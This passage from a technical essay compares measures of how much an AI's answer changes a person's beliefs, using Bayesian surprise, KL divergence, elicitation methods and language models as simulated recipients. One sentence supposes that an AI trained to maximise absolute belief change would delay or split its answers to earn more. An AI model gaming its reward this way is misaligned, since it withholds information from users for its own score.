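The absolute change gives a higher total when the reply comes first because the reply often moves the engineer's belief in a direction that the inspection then reverses. A false alarm raises her belief to 50%, and the inspection then lowers it to zero. A distance in the mathematical sense never makes a detour shorter than the direct route, and Frankel and Kamenica proved that no such distance can be valid. The squared change is not such a distance, because going from 10% to 50% and then to 90% scores 0.32 in total (0.16 for each step), while going straight from 10% to 90% scores 0.64.

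Squared change passes the test because its expected value equals the expected fall in variance. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and zero once the inspection has settled the matter. The total is therefore 0.09 in either order. Bayesian surprise passes for the same reason, with entropy in place of variance. Every valid measure has a partner of this kind, a measure of uncertainty $H$ whose expected fall equals the expected belief change. For a yes-or-no question, with prior $q$ and posterior $p$, the two are related by

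$$d(p, q) = H(q) - H(p) + H'(q)\,(p - q)$$

where $H'(q)$ is the slope of the uncertainty curve at the prior. With entropy as $H$, the formula gives the KL divergence. For the reply "unsafe", the first two terms are the entropy reduction of −0.53 bits that Lindley's score assigns to it. The slope of the entropy curve at 10% is 3.17, so the last term is 3.17 × 0.40, or 1.27, and the total is 0.74 bits. Over all the possible replies the last term averages to zero, because a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior. This is why entropy reduction and Bayesian surprise have the same average.

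The KL divergence with the prior first, as in Baldi's 2002 paper, is not a valid measure. If two independent AIs reply about the bridge, the total score averages 0.40 bits when the engineer updates after each reply and 0.58 bits when she takes in both at once. Frankel and Kamenica showed that a measure that scores no change as zero is order-invariant if and only if these two averages are always equal.

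Validity also matters to anyone who pays for information. Frankel and Kamenica considered a seller who is paid for each change in a buyer's beliefs and can delay information or release it in parts. They proved that the valid measures are the only payment rules that never reward him for delaying or splitting it. If the buyer paid by absolute change, a seller who already had the inspection result could expect 18 points for sending it immediately, but 25 if he first sent a hint as reliable as the AI's reply. An AI system trained to maximise absolute belief change would have the same incentive to drag out its answers.

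Ginebra set a looser standard for scoring a single observation. For each prior, he accepts any non-negative convex function of the posterior that is zero when the posterior equals the prior. Absolute change meets this standard. Ginebra considers one prior at a time, while Frankel and Kamenica require a single decision problem to fit every prior. Absolute change is therefore reasonable for comparing possible replies to one question from one prior, but unsuitable for totals over a conversation.

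### Forecasters and gamblers

The KL divergence corresponds to a decision problem, a forecasting contest with a logarithmic score. The forecaster reports a probability for each possibility and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the one that turns out to be true. Her best strategy is to report what she believes. If the engineer now believes 50% but still reports her old 10%, her expected score is 0.74 bits lower than if she reported 50%, so the news was worth 0.74 bits to her. The calculation is the same as for the colleague's excess surprise at the inspection.

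Frankel and Kamenica credit this justification to Kelly (1956), whose version involved gambling. Suppose a bookmaker's odds match the engineer's prior, so a dollar on "unsafe" returns 10 dollars if the bridge is unsafe, and a dollar on "safe" returns 1.11 dollars if it is safe. She must stake all her money but can divide it between the two bets. To maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, she should divide the money in proportion to her beliefs. Before the reply, she stakes 10% on "unsafe" and 90% on "safe", and gets her money back whatever happens.

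After the answer "unsafe", she stakes half her money on each outcome. Her money grows fivefold if the bridge is unsafe and shrinks to 56% if it is safe. In base-2 logarithms, these are changes of +2.32 and −0.85, which average 0.74 if both outcomes are equally likely. Over a long series of such bets, her money would grow by a factor of about 1.67 per bet. The bookmaker's odds do not affect how much she gains by changing her stakes, because they multiply the returns on the old and new stakes equally.

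This also explains why the KL divergence is so sensitive to possibilities that the prior nearly ruled out. Someone who stakes nothing on the outcome that occurs is left with zero wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. According to Frankel and Kamenica, no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. Most real decisions have limited stakes, so a very large Bayesian surprise can greatly exceed the practical value of the news.

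A different attitude to risk can reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2012), in *The Appeal of Information Transactions*, studied investors who can buy information before they trade at prices that match their prior. They derived an index for ranking these purchases, using investors whose aversion to risk does not depend on their wealth. For these investors, the relevant measure of each signal is the KL divergence with the prior first and the posterior second. This is consistent with the validity theorem, because the prices, and therefore the decision problem, change with the prior. But it means that choosing a measure by "the value of information to an investor" does not settle which version to use.

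### Expected and actual gains in accuracy

In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji measure the inaccuracy of a person's beliefs by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. They interpret Bayesian surprise as the gain in accuracy over her old beliefs that she expects, judging by her new ones.

The reply "unsafe" made her more accurate only if the bridge is unsafe. In that case, it raised the probability she gave to the truth from 10% to 50%, a gain of 2.32 bits. **If the bridge is safe, the reply lowered that probability from 90% to 50%, a loss of 0.85 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is still +0.74 bits.** If the AI is as reliable as she thinks, the gains and losses average out to a gain of 0.74 bits. If it raises alarms only about safe bridges, she would lose 0.85 bits with each alarm while expecting a gain.

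Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, proposed a measure that can register such losses. It uses a third distribution $r$, which they call the view, for the best available judgement of what is true:

$$I_r = \sum_h r(h)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)}$$

If the view is the recipient's own posterior, the score is the KL divergence. If the truth is known, the view gives it a probability of 1, and the score is the actual gain or loss. If an expert has examined the evidence but still has doubts, the view can be the expert's probabilities.

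Duersch and Catanach illustrated the difference with a program that reads handwritten digits. Before the program saw the image, each digit from 0 to 9 had a probability of 10%. For one image, the program then gave 95.2% to the digit 0 and 0.1% to the digit 3. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled the image as a 3, and the program's prediction scored −7.11 bits against that label. When they corrected the label to 0, the score rose to +3.25 bits. The KL divergence was 3.02 bits in both cases because it does not depend on the label. With the signed score, a wrong judgement about the truth can therefore make a good answer look very bad.

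The signed score helps explain why the Bayesian surprise of successive answers does not add up. When two independent "unsafe" replies take the engineer from 10% to 50% to 90%, the two steps total 1.27 bits, but a single jump from 10% to 90% scores 2.54. This is because Bayesian surprise scores each step using the beliefs she holds after that step. If both steps are scored using her final belief of 90%, the first reply scores 2.00 bits and the second 0.53, which add up to the score for the jump, apart from rounding. The first reply scores higher in hindsight because the second makes it more likely that the first was correct.

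Duersch and Catanach proved that the scores for successive steps always add up to the score for the whole change when all are judged from the same view. As a result, scores can cancel. Suppose the second AI replies "safe" and the engineer returns to a 10% belief that the bridge is unsafe. Judged from 10%, the first reply scores −0.53 bits and the second +0.53. The total of zero correctly reflects that she ended up where she started, but not that for a while she thought the bridge was as likely as not to be unsafe.

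If a useful measure is never negative, its scores for individual steps can't always add up to its score for the overall change. A move from 10% to 50% and back would have to score zero in total, because the belief ends where it started, so each step would have to score zero. Frankel and Kamenica note that even the weaker requirement that two pieces of news always have the same total score in either order would leave only a measure that is always zero. They therefore require order-invariance only on average. To describe a whole conversation, it makes sense to compare the recipient's first beliefs with her last. The sum of the steps instead measures how much she changed her mind along the way.

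### Rival measures

The next table compares Bayesian surprise with four alternatives. Total variation is the amount of probability that the answer moves between possibilities. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the absolute change in the probability of "yes". The shift in the mean is the change in the expected value of some quantity, which here is 1 for an unsafe bridge and 0 for a safe one. The change in log-odds is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer multiplies the odds.

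*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) introduces the last measure, confidence-corrected surprise. It is the KL divergence of the recipient's prior from the posterior of a hypothetical naive observer, who thought every possibility equally likely before receiving the same answer.

| Measure | First "unsafe" (10% to 50%) | Second "unsafe" (50% to 90%) | "Safe" (10% to 1.2%) | Uninformative reply (stays at 10%) |
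|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total variation (points) | 40 | 40 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Shift in the mean | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.088 | 0 |
| Change in log-odds (bits) | +3.17 | +3.17 | −3.17 | 0 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (bits) | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.53 |

Confidence-corrected surprise is zero for the answer "safe", which changes the engineer's belief, and 0.53 bits for a reply that tells her nothing. It measures how strongly an answer conflicts with a committed opinion. It does not measure belief change, and Faraji and colleagues did not design it to. In one of their examples, two colleagues both give a candidate for chief executive a 25% chance, but one strongly favours another candidate and the other has no opinion. If the 25% candidate wins, surprisal and Bayesian surprise are about 2 bits for both, but confidence-corrected surprise is higher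 for the one who had committed to a favourite.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Information Surprise* that someone with a lot of past data barely changes their beliefs after one new observation, so Bayesian surprise can overlook a rare but important anomaly. Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for its class. But if the physicists' beliefs really didn't change, a measure of belief change should be close to zero, and detecting anomalies is a separate task.

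The change in log-odds measures the strength of the evidence. It is attractive for comparing AI systems because it adds up exactly over independent replies and doesn't require knowing the prior. But it is the same for an engineer who raises the probability she gives a claim from 10% to 50% as for one who raises it from one in a million to nine in a million, even though the second engineer has hardly changed her mind.

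Unlike the KL divergence, the shift in the mean depends on how close the possibilities are to each other. Roche and Shogenji give the example of someone who puts 70% on President Kennedy having died in 1961, and 10% each on 1962, 1963 and all other years together. New evidence moves the 70% to 1962 and leaves 10% on 1961. The Bayesian surprise is 1.68 bits, and would be the same if the 70% had moved to 1963, the correct year. The move to 1962 doesn't change the person's logarithmic score, because 1963 still has 10%. But 1962 is closer to the truth than 1961, and the shift in the mean would reflect this.

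The mean of a belief distribution can stay the same even when the beliefs change a lot. Suppose an engineer is nearly sure that a bridge will last another 20 years, and an answer then persuades her that it is equally likely to fail this year or last 40 years. The bridge's expected lifetime is still about 20 years.

### Does the choice of measure affect the conclusions?

Sometimes the choice of measure doesn't matter. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, because both then rank every case in the same order. For yes-or-no questions, total variation and squared change are indistinguishable, so a study that only ranks answers can use either. Bayesian surprise is not interchangeable with them, since it gives different scores to two 40-point changes in the table.

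Roche and Shogenji object that if information is just the divergence between old and new beliefs, many formulas are equally sensible and the conclusions depend on which one a researcher picks. For example, one answer might raise the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 10%, and another might raise the probability of rain from 50% to 65%. The second causes the larger change by total variation (15 points against 9.9), but the first does by Bayesian surprise (0.53 bits against 0.07). Averaging over possible answers doesn't always remove the disagreement. Roche and Shogenji give an example in which mutual information and expected total variation rank two sources of information in opposite orders.

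Whether a general principle holds can also depend on the measure. Suppose the AI never sees the bridge and relies entirely on an inspector's report. One would expect its reply to reveal at least as much about the report as about the bridge. This always holds for mutual information, but Roche and Shogenji constructed a case of the same form in which it fails for squared change. The squared change was about 0.046 for the intermediate source (here, the report) and 0.059 for the more distant fact (here, the bridge).

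Their own solution is to interpret the KL divergence as the expected gain in accuracy and then ask which accuracy scores are acceptable. They require that honest reporting be the unique best strategy and that a higher probability for the truth always give a better score. When there are three or more possibilities, only the logarithmic score meets both requirements. The best-known alternative, the quadratic or Brier score, fails the second. In their example, one forecaster gives the truth 38% and splits the rest evenly between two false possibilities. Another gives the truth 40% but puts 55% on one of the false ones. The Brier score favours the first forecaster, who gave the truth a lower probability.

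As Roche and Shogenji acknowledge, this argument does not work for yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, the probability of the true one determines the probability of the false one, so the Brier score also meets both requirements. The Brier score leads to squared change as the measure, so their argument gives no reason to prefer 0.74 bits to a squared change of 0.16 for the engineer's first alarm.

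Duersch and Catanach's argument also applies here. They require that scores for independent subjects add up, and together with their other conditions this leaves only the logarithmic formula. If the engineer hears "unsafe" about two unrelated bridges, and each probability goes from 10% to 50%, the Bayesian surprise over all four combinations of safe and unsafe is 1.47 bits, twice the figure for one bridge. Total variation doesn't add up in this way, since it is 40 points for one bridge and 56 over the four combinations. An answer from an AI system often covers several subjects, so this property is a good reason to use Bayesian surprise as the standard measure. For a single yes-or-no question, also reporting the two probabilities takes no extra work and lets readers apply any measure they prefer.

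### Which possibilities to include

The score also depends on the hypothesis space. Suppose the AI replies "unsafe, according to report 731", and the engineer had considered 1,024 report numbers equally likely. If the hypothesis space covers only the bridge's safety, the Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits. If it also covers the report's number, the surprise is 10.74 bits, 10 of them from a detail she probably doesn't care about.

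Adding details to the list can never lower the score. Write $h$ for the original possibilities and $k$ for the added details. The chain rule, which Duersch and Catanach derive for their general measure, then gives

$$D(h \text{ and } k) = D(h) + \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, D(k \text{ given } h)$$

Each $D$ is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. The last term is the change in belief about the details assuming one of the original possibilities is true, averaged over those possibilities. It cannot be negative, because it is an average of KL divergences. It is zero if the answer affects beliefs about the details only through the original question. For example, if the insurance premium depends only on whether the bridge is safe, adding the premium to the list leaves the score at 0.74 bits.

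Even the contrast between rare data and informative data depends on which hypotheses are included. Television snow has almost no Bayesian surprise for a viewer whose hypotheses concern the signal. But when the hypotheses include the exact content of the message, Bayesian surprise equals surprisal. If the viewer's hypotheses include every possible pattern of dots, each frame shows which pattern occurred, so its Bayesian surprise is 307,200 bits, the same as its surprisal.

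If the list of possibilities is too short, the score can miss an important change. Suppose the engineer's 10% for "unsafe" consists of 9% for a slow sag, which gives people time to leave, and 1% for a sudden collapse. An answer then swaps the two figures. Her probability that the bridge is unsafe is still 10%, so a list containing only "safe" and "unsafe" gives a score of zero. Listing the two kinds of failure separately gives 0.25 bits. That is only a third of the score for the first alarm, even though a sudden collapse is now nine times as likely, because the formula weights possibilities by their probability, not by how much harm they would do.

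One can also measure changes in beliefs about either causes or their consequences. Wang and colleagues describe a variant called postdictive surprise, which measures the change in predictions of what will be observed instead of in beliefs about the underlying facts. Suppose 2% of unsafe bridges collapse within a year and safe ones never do. The reply "unsafe" then raises the engineer's probability of a collapse this year from 0.2% to 1%, which is a Bayesian surprise of only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.74 for the bridge's safety. Duersch and Catanach proved that if an answer affects beliefs about a consequence only by changing beliefs about its cause, the Bayesian surprise for the consequence cannot exceed that for the cause. Measuring beliefs about more distant consequences can therefore make the same answer look much less influential.

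Which of these figures is right depends on what the measurement is for, so a formula alone can't determine it. An evaluator interested in safety would include sudden collapse in the list of possibilities and leave out report numbers. Evaluators should fix the list before the answers arrive, because adding possibilities afterwards can make almost any answer look influential. A separate score for each question is also more useful than one total, because a reader can see whether 10 bits came from the state of the bridge or from the number on the report.

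## What if the recipient's prior beliefs are unknown?

The 0.74 bits for the reply "unsafe" apply only to an engineer who started with a 10% belief that the bridge was unsafe. The same reply from the same AI has a different Bayesian surprise for people who started with a different belief.

| Prior that the bridge is unsafe | Posterior after "unsafe" | Change in points | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
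|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 | 0.10 |

The reply multiplies the odds by nine in every row, but it has little effect on people who were already nearly certain either way. Even the ranking of two answers can depend on the prior. For an engineer who starts at 10%, "unsafe" scores nearly eight times as much as "safe", and for one who starts at 90% the two scores change places. **An answer therefore has no single impact, only one for each recipient.**

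An evaluator who doesn't know the prior can ask people for it, average over a population, calculate a limit that holds for every prior, or use a language model in place of the recipient.

### Asking people before and after

The obvious method is to ask people for a probability before and after they read the answer, as Wu and colleagues did. Economists often pay participants for accuracy to encourage careful, honest answers. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the reported probability and what turns out to be true. The rule is proper if honest reporting is always the person's best choice (Liu and Saona, 2026, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*).

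A scoring rule can be proper for one person but not for another. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst reports the probability that a project will succeed and receives 100 minus 100 times the squared error. An analyst who believes the probability is 75% and reports it receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, so she expects 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers. If an AI's answer raised an extremely cautious person's belief from 50% to 75%, she might report 50% both times, and her measured Bayesian surprise would be zero instead of 0.19 bits.

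The binarized scoring rule is meant to solve this by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however cautious they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance on a slider. Because the students already knew the right answer, the researchers could see which reports were false.

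Many of the reported beliefs were false, and these tended to be too close to 50%. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the error rate was above 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The payment scheme seems to have caused the problem. Students who received no figures about the payments made far fewer false reports, with no systematic pull towards 50%. Another group made more false reports as it gradually learned the figures.

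People have little incentive to report their beliefs accurately when they are nearly certain, which is where Bayesian surprise is most sensitive to errors. Under this rule, someone who believes 99% but reports 89% lowers her overall chance of winning the 8-dollar prize from 99% to 98%, which costs her 8 cents on average. If an answer then lowers her belief to 50% and she reports that honestly, the Bayesian surprise is 2.33 bits when calculated from her actual beliefs but only 0.68 bits when calculated from her reports.

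Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, when participants weren't shown the payment figures, but this difference disappeared when they were. A study of AI answers could similarly misidentify which users change their minds, so it seems better to pay participants for accuracy without showing them the figures.

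Paying people to report their beliefs can also affect what they do before they report. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, consider someone who answers a question and then earns money for accurately judging whether the answer was correct. If the second payment is large enough, the person can earn more by giving an answer they know is wrong and then reporting complete confidence that it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart work out which questions researchers can reward without distorting the original choice. Paying people for beliefs about facts outside their control, such as the state of a bridge, avoids this problem.

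Asking someone for their prior belief can change it, because the question itself can be evidence. An engineer who is asked "How likely is it that this bridge is unsafe?" may take the question as a hint. If she thinks people ask this twice as often about unsafe bridges as about safe ones, the question raises her belief from 10% to 18%. The researcher then records 18% as the engineer's prior and misses the change that the question caused. Asking about many bridges, including the relevant one, would weaken the hint.

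Slider noise is harder to remove because Bayesian surprise is never negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out over a large sample. If a person's belief stays at 10% but they report 20% the second time, the score is 0.06 bits, more than half the engineer's score for the "safe" reply. A control group that reports twice but reads something irrelevant in between gives an estimate of how much of the score comes from noise and from being asked to report a belief.

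### Averaging over a population

A company that publishes an answer to millions of people can't ask all of them about their beliefs, but it could survey a sample and calculate an average. Averaging the beliefs before calculating Bayesian surprise can hide changes. Suppose that one reader's belief in a claim rises from 30% to 70% and another's falls from 70% to 30%. Their average belief is 50% before and after, which gives a Bayesian surprise of zero. Calculating the surprise for each reader first gives 0.49 bits for both, so the average is also 0.49 bits.

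Two Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods can't move in opposite directions, because the answer multiplies both their odds by the same factor. These two readers must therefore disagree about how reliable the AI is. Their changes in belief would be warranted if the first thought the AI was right about 84% of the time and the second thought it was wrong about 84% of the time.

Averaging beliefs before scoring can also understate the change when everyone's beliefs move in the same direction. If the table's four priors belong to four engineers, the reply "unsafe" raises their average belief from 38% to 62%, which scores 0.17 bits. The average of their individual scores is 0.38 bits. The KL divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions, so the score for the average beliefs cannot exceed the average of the individual scores.

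*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The overall distribution of views hardly changed, but this hid changes in individual views. Many people kept their original view while some moved a long way, and the size of individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.87 points.

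The average score still describes only one population. The reply "unsafe" averages 0.74 bits among engineers who all start at 10%, and 0.15 bits among members of the public who all start at 1%. An average of 0.1 bits could also mean either that everyone moved slightly or that one reader in thirty moved by 3 bits. The second case is probably more worrying for safety, so an evaluator should report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

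### Limits that hold for every prior

If the likelihoods are known, one can limit the change without knowing anything about the prior. In Bayes' rule, the total probability of the answer is an average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior, so it can't be less than the smallest of them. Therefore

$$\frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)} = \frac{P(a \mid h)}{P(a)} \le \frac{\text{largest likelihood}}{\text{smallest likelihood}}$$

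Bayesian surprise is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the right-hand side. For the reply "unsafe", the likelihoods are 90% and 10%, so their ratio is 9 and the limit is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

No engineer can get close to that limit of 3.17 bits, because she would have to go from almost certain that the bridge was safe to almost certain that it was unsafe, and a single reply of this strength can't change her belief that much. Across all possible priors, the highest score is 0.82 bits, for an engineer who starts with an 18% probability that the bridge is unsafe. This tighter limit holds for any number of possibilities, as long as the largest likelihood is at most nine times the smallest. That is because the score is highest when every possibility has either the largest or the smallest likelihood, which leaves two groups that behave like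 "safe" and "unsafe".

| How often the AI is right | Largest likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio (bits) | Highest possible surprise (bits) | Prior that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3.17 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 99% | 99 | 6.63 | 3.04 | 3.7% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9.96 | 5.74 | 0.6% |
| Always | Infinite | None | None | None |

The limit makes the unknown prior much less of a problem for simple answers. For example, an "unsafe" reply from an AI with 90% accuracy scores between 0 and 0.82 bits, whatever the reader believed beforehand. Unlike the limit for a channel of *n* bits, this limit applies to every individual reply.

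However, the limit holds only if the recipient follows Bayes' rule and uses the same likelihoods as the evaluator. Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time but an engineer thinks it is right 99.9% of the time. If the AI answers "unsafe", her probability for that answer rises from 10% to 99%, a Bayesian surprise of 3.22 bits. That is about four times the 0.82-bit ceiling and also exceeds the looser limit of 3.17 bits. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but she overestimates the AI's accuracy. The limit therefore doesn't cover excessive trust, which is one of the main things an evaluator of AI answers would want to detect.

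The likelihoods are also hard to measure for longer answers. A laboratory can test how often an AI says "unsafe" about unsafe bridges, but not how often it would write a particular three-paragraph argument, because the laboratory would probably never see the same argument twice. It could group the answers by conclusion and calculate a limit for each group, but readers also respond to the argument, so the limit might not hold for them.

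### A language model as the recipient

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times, each time with no memory of having been asked before. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) use this in *AUTODISCOVERY*, a system that explores a dataset without being given a research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and analyse the results. The system chooses what to investigate next by looking for results that would change a language model's beliefs.

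To measure a belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true or false, then shows it the experimental results and asks another 30 times. It uses the replies to estimate the model's degree of belief that the data support the hypothesis, a number between 0 and 1. Since 30 replies can't determine that number exactly, a Beta distribution represents the uncertainty about it. This distribution has two parameters, which work like running counts of "true" and "false" replies. Its mean is the "true" count divided by the total, and it narrows as the counts grow.

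Both counts start at 1, which represents having no opinion. If the model says "true" $k_1$ times out of $n$ before the results and $k_2$ times out of $n$ afterwards, the two distributions are

$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_1,\; 1 + n - k_1)$$

$$\text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_1 + k_2,\; 1 + 2n - k_1 - k_2)$$

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. For example, suppose the model outputs "true" in 27 of 30 replies before the experiment and 6 of 30 afterwards. The prior is Beta(28, 4), with a mean of 88%. The posterior is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 55%, because the formula adds the new replies to the old ones instead of discarding the old ones.

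The KL divergence between these two distributions is about 12 bits. For a yes-or-no belief that falls from 88% to 55%, it would be 0.47 bits. The difference comes from the hypothesis space, which here consists of every possible value of the model's degree of belief. The sharp prior distribution had almost ruled out values near 55%, so the score is very high. The score also depends on the number of replies. With 300 replies in each round and the same proportions, it would be roughly ten times as high, even though the model's opinion would be the same. Scores from this method therefore can't be compared with the scores for the bridge.

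The search earned one point for each result that moved the mean belief from one side of 50% to the other and nothing for any other result, regardless of the number of bits. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "surprisal" for such a result, rather than for the rarity of an answer. The drop from 88% to 55% would have earned nothing despite its 12 bits, because both values are above 50%. In effect, the system looked for what Wu and colleagues call belief switches.

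The researchers ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It used a tree search, which returns to lines of enquiry that have produced surprises but also tries neglected ones. With GPT-4o as the language model, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler methods and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. More of the surprises refuted hypotheses the model had rated likely than confirmed ones it had rated unlikely.

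Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the model's surprises would also surprise people. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses. Of the hypotheses that the system found by Bayesian surprise, 67% were also surprising to the experts. The figure was 11% when the system instead asked the model whether it was surprised, 15% when it searched for interesting hypotheses, and 21% when it searched for useful ones. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after the evidence therefore predicted the experts' surprise much better than asking the model to describe its own.

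But the 67% doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed by the same amount as a person's would. The experts gave their belief in each hypothesis only once, on a slider, so the study could compare their expectations with the results but could not measure how much their beliefs changed. The figure also reflects agreement only about which side of 50% a belief was on, not about the size of the surprise in bits. For about a third of these discoveries, the model was a poor guide to what the experts had expected.

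### What the 2026 revision changed

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a list of changes to the method, including a test of why the formula combines the two sets of replies instead of taking the model's later replies as its posterior. GPT-4o initially gave the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan a probability of 0.96. It was then shown 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it. The later replies alone gave a probability of 0.51, about what it would be if the model had no opinion. Combining both sets with the formula gave 0.74.

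They conclude that the model can't be trusted to combine its prior with new evidence, so the system must combine them explicitly. The test does show that GPT-4o neglected its prior, but 0.74 isn't clearly the right answer either. If the 25 supporting facts are exactly as strong as the 25 opposing facts, their likelihood ratios cancel, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. The formula gives 0.74 because it counts the 30 later replies as new observations with the same weight as the 30 earlier ones. For a yes-or-no belief, the Bayesian surprise of the same 50 facts would be 1.31 bits with the model's own posterior, 0.42 bits with the formula's, and zero if the evidence cancels.

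The formula also makes complete reversals impossible. If a model output "true" 30 times before an experiment and "false" 30 times after it, the final mean would be exactly 50%. The revised version removes this restriction by letting researchers choose how much weight to give the new evidence. However, the size of the change then depends partly on the weight they choose.

Two other changes concern how the model expresses its beliefs. If a model is 75% confident that a statement is true and can only answer "true" or "false", it will probably answer "true" nearly every time, which makes it look almost certain. The new version offers five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", with "maybe true" counting as 0.75. The model can also decline to comment, which distinguishes a lack of knowledge from evenly balanced evidence.

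The revision also replaced the KL divergence with the change in the mean belief, which the researchers found sufficient and easier to interpret. The search's reward is now proportional to that change, instead of one point for crossing 50%. This loses the KL divergence's sensitivity to possibilities that the prior nearly ruled out, but it seems sensible here because the change in the mean doesn't grow tenfold when someone collects ten times as many replies. The change still depends somewhat on the settings, so the researchers divide it by the largest change they allow.

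### Do language models update as Bayesians?

GPT-4o gave too much weight to the evidence, but other models give it too little. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used a test that works for any prior, since evidence should change the log odds by the log of the likelihood ratio. For instance, they measured how far the statement "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, and compared this with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

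Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them changed their beliefs too little. On average, even the best model in the main comparison made only about 48% of the change in log-odds that its own likelihoods implied. If that model stood in for the engineer, "unsafe" would raise its belief from 10% to about 24% instead of 50%, and the Bayesian surprise would be 0.12 bits instead of 0.74. The models were fairly small, with up to about 15 billion parameters, and were trained only to predict text.

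More recent models do much better if they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins so that models couldn't rely on memory. They gave each model a prior, the likelihoods and a series of experimental results, and calculated the KL divergence between the correct posterior and the model's. The models' posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but with it they were almost exact in the simple version of the task. A harder version required a numerical simulation, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could do accurately when it could run code.

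The same study found that when models were asked for each belief in a separate conversation, their answers often broke the rules of probability. For most of the models and rules tested, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule, for example because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes did not add up to 1. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. But in a single conversation the model can see its earlier answer and may adjust the new one to fit, which makes changes in belief harder to measure.

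The wording of a prompt can also affect the beliefs a model reports. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, likelihoods and a posterior, and checked whether these were consistent. When GPT-4o mini stated probabilities directly, the root-mean-square error between its posterior and the one given by Bayes' rule was about 20 percentage points. When the researchers instead asked how many times out of ten it would call the claim true, the error rose to 42 points. Models also moved further towards an opinion introduced with "I believe" than towards the same opinion attributed to a named third person. An evaluator who describes the recipient's views in the prompt could therefore change the belief they are trying to measure.

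*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) highlights another requirement, that a Bayesian's expected future belief must equal the present one. Earlier experiments found that language models violate it. Without this property, the average Bayesian surprise need not equal the mutual information, and the limits based on counting bits need not hold. But inconsistent answers don't prove that a model has no beliefs. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes, a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities.

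### Can a model replace a person?

Even a perfectly Bayesian model needs the right prior. Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in their protein task, so the near-exact results show that models can calculate the warranted change in belief, but not that they can guess what a particular person believed beforehand.

Pohl and colleagues tested this directly. They gave six language models a description of each of their 391 participants, including age, education, personality and familiarity with the topic, and asked the models to predict the person's initial opinion. All six failed to reproduce the range of opinions that people held, and predicted too few strong ones. When the models had to work from these guesses, their predictions of people's later opinions were also systematically wrong. **The unknown prior was exactly what the models could not supply.**

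When the researchers gave the models each person's real initial opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting that person's later opinion. But errors in opposite directions can cancel here too. GPT-5 Mini's average prediction was only 0.01 points from the human average on the five-point scale, while its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a typical error of 0.64 points.

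In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), language models that played the parts of 341 real participants were too easily swayed by other people's opinions. The models changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, whereas people tended either to keep their view or to change it substantially. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the participants' own rankings.

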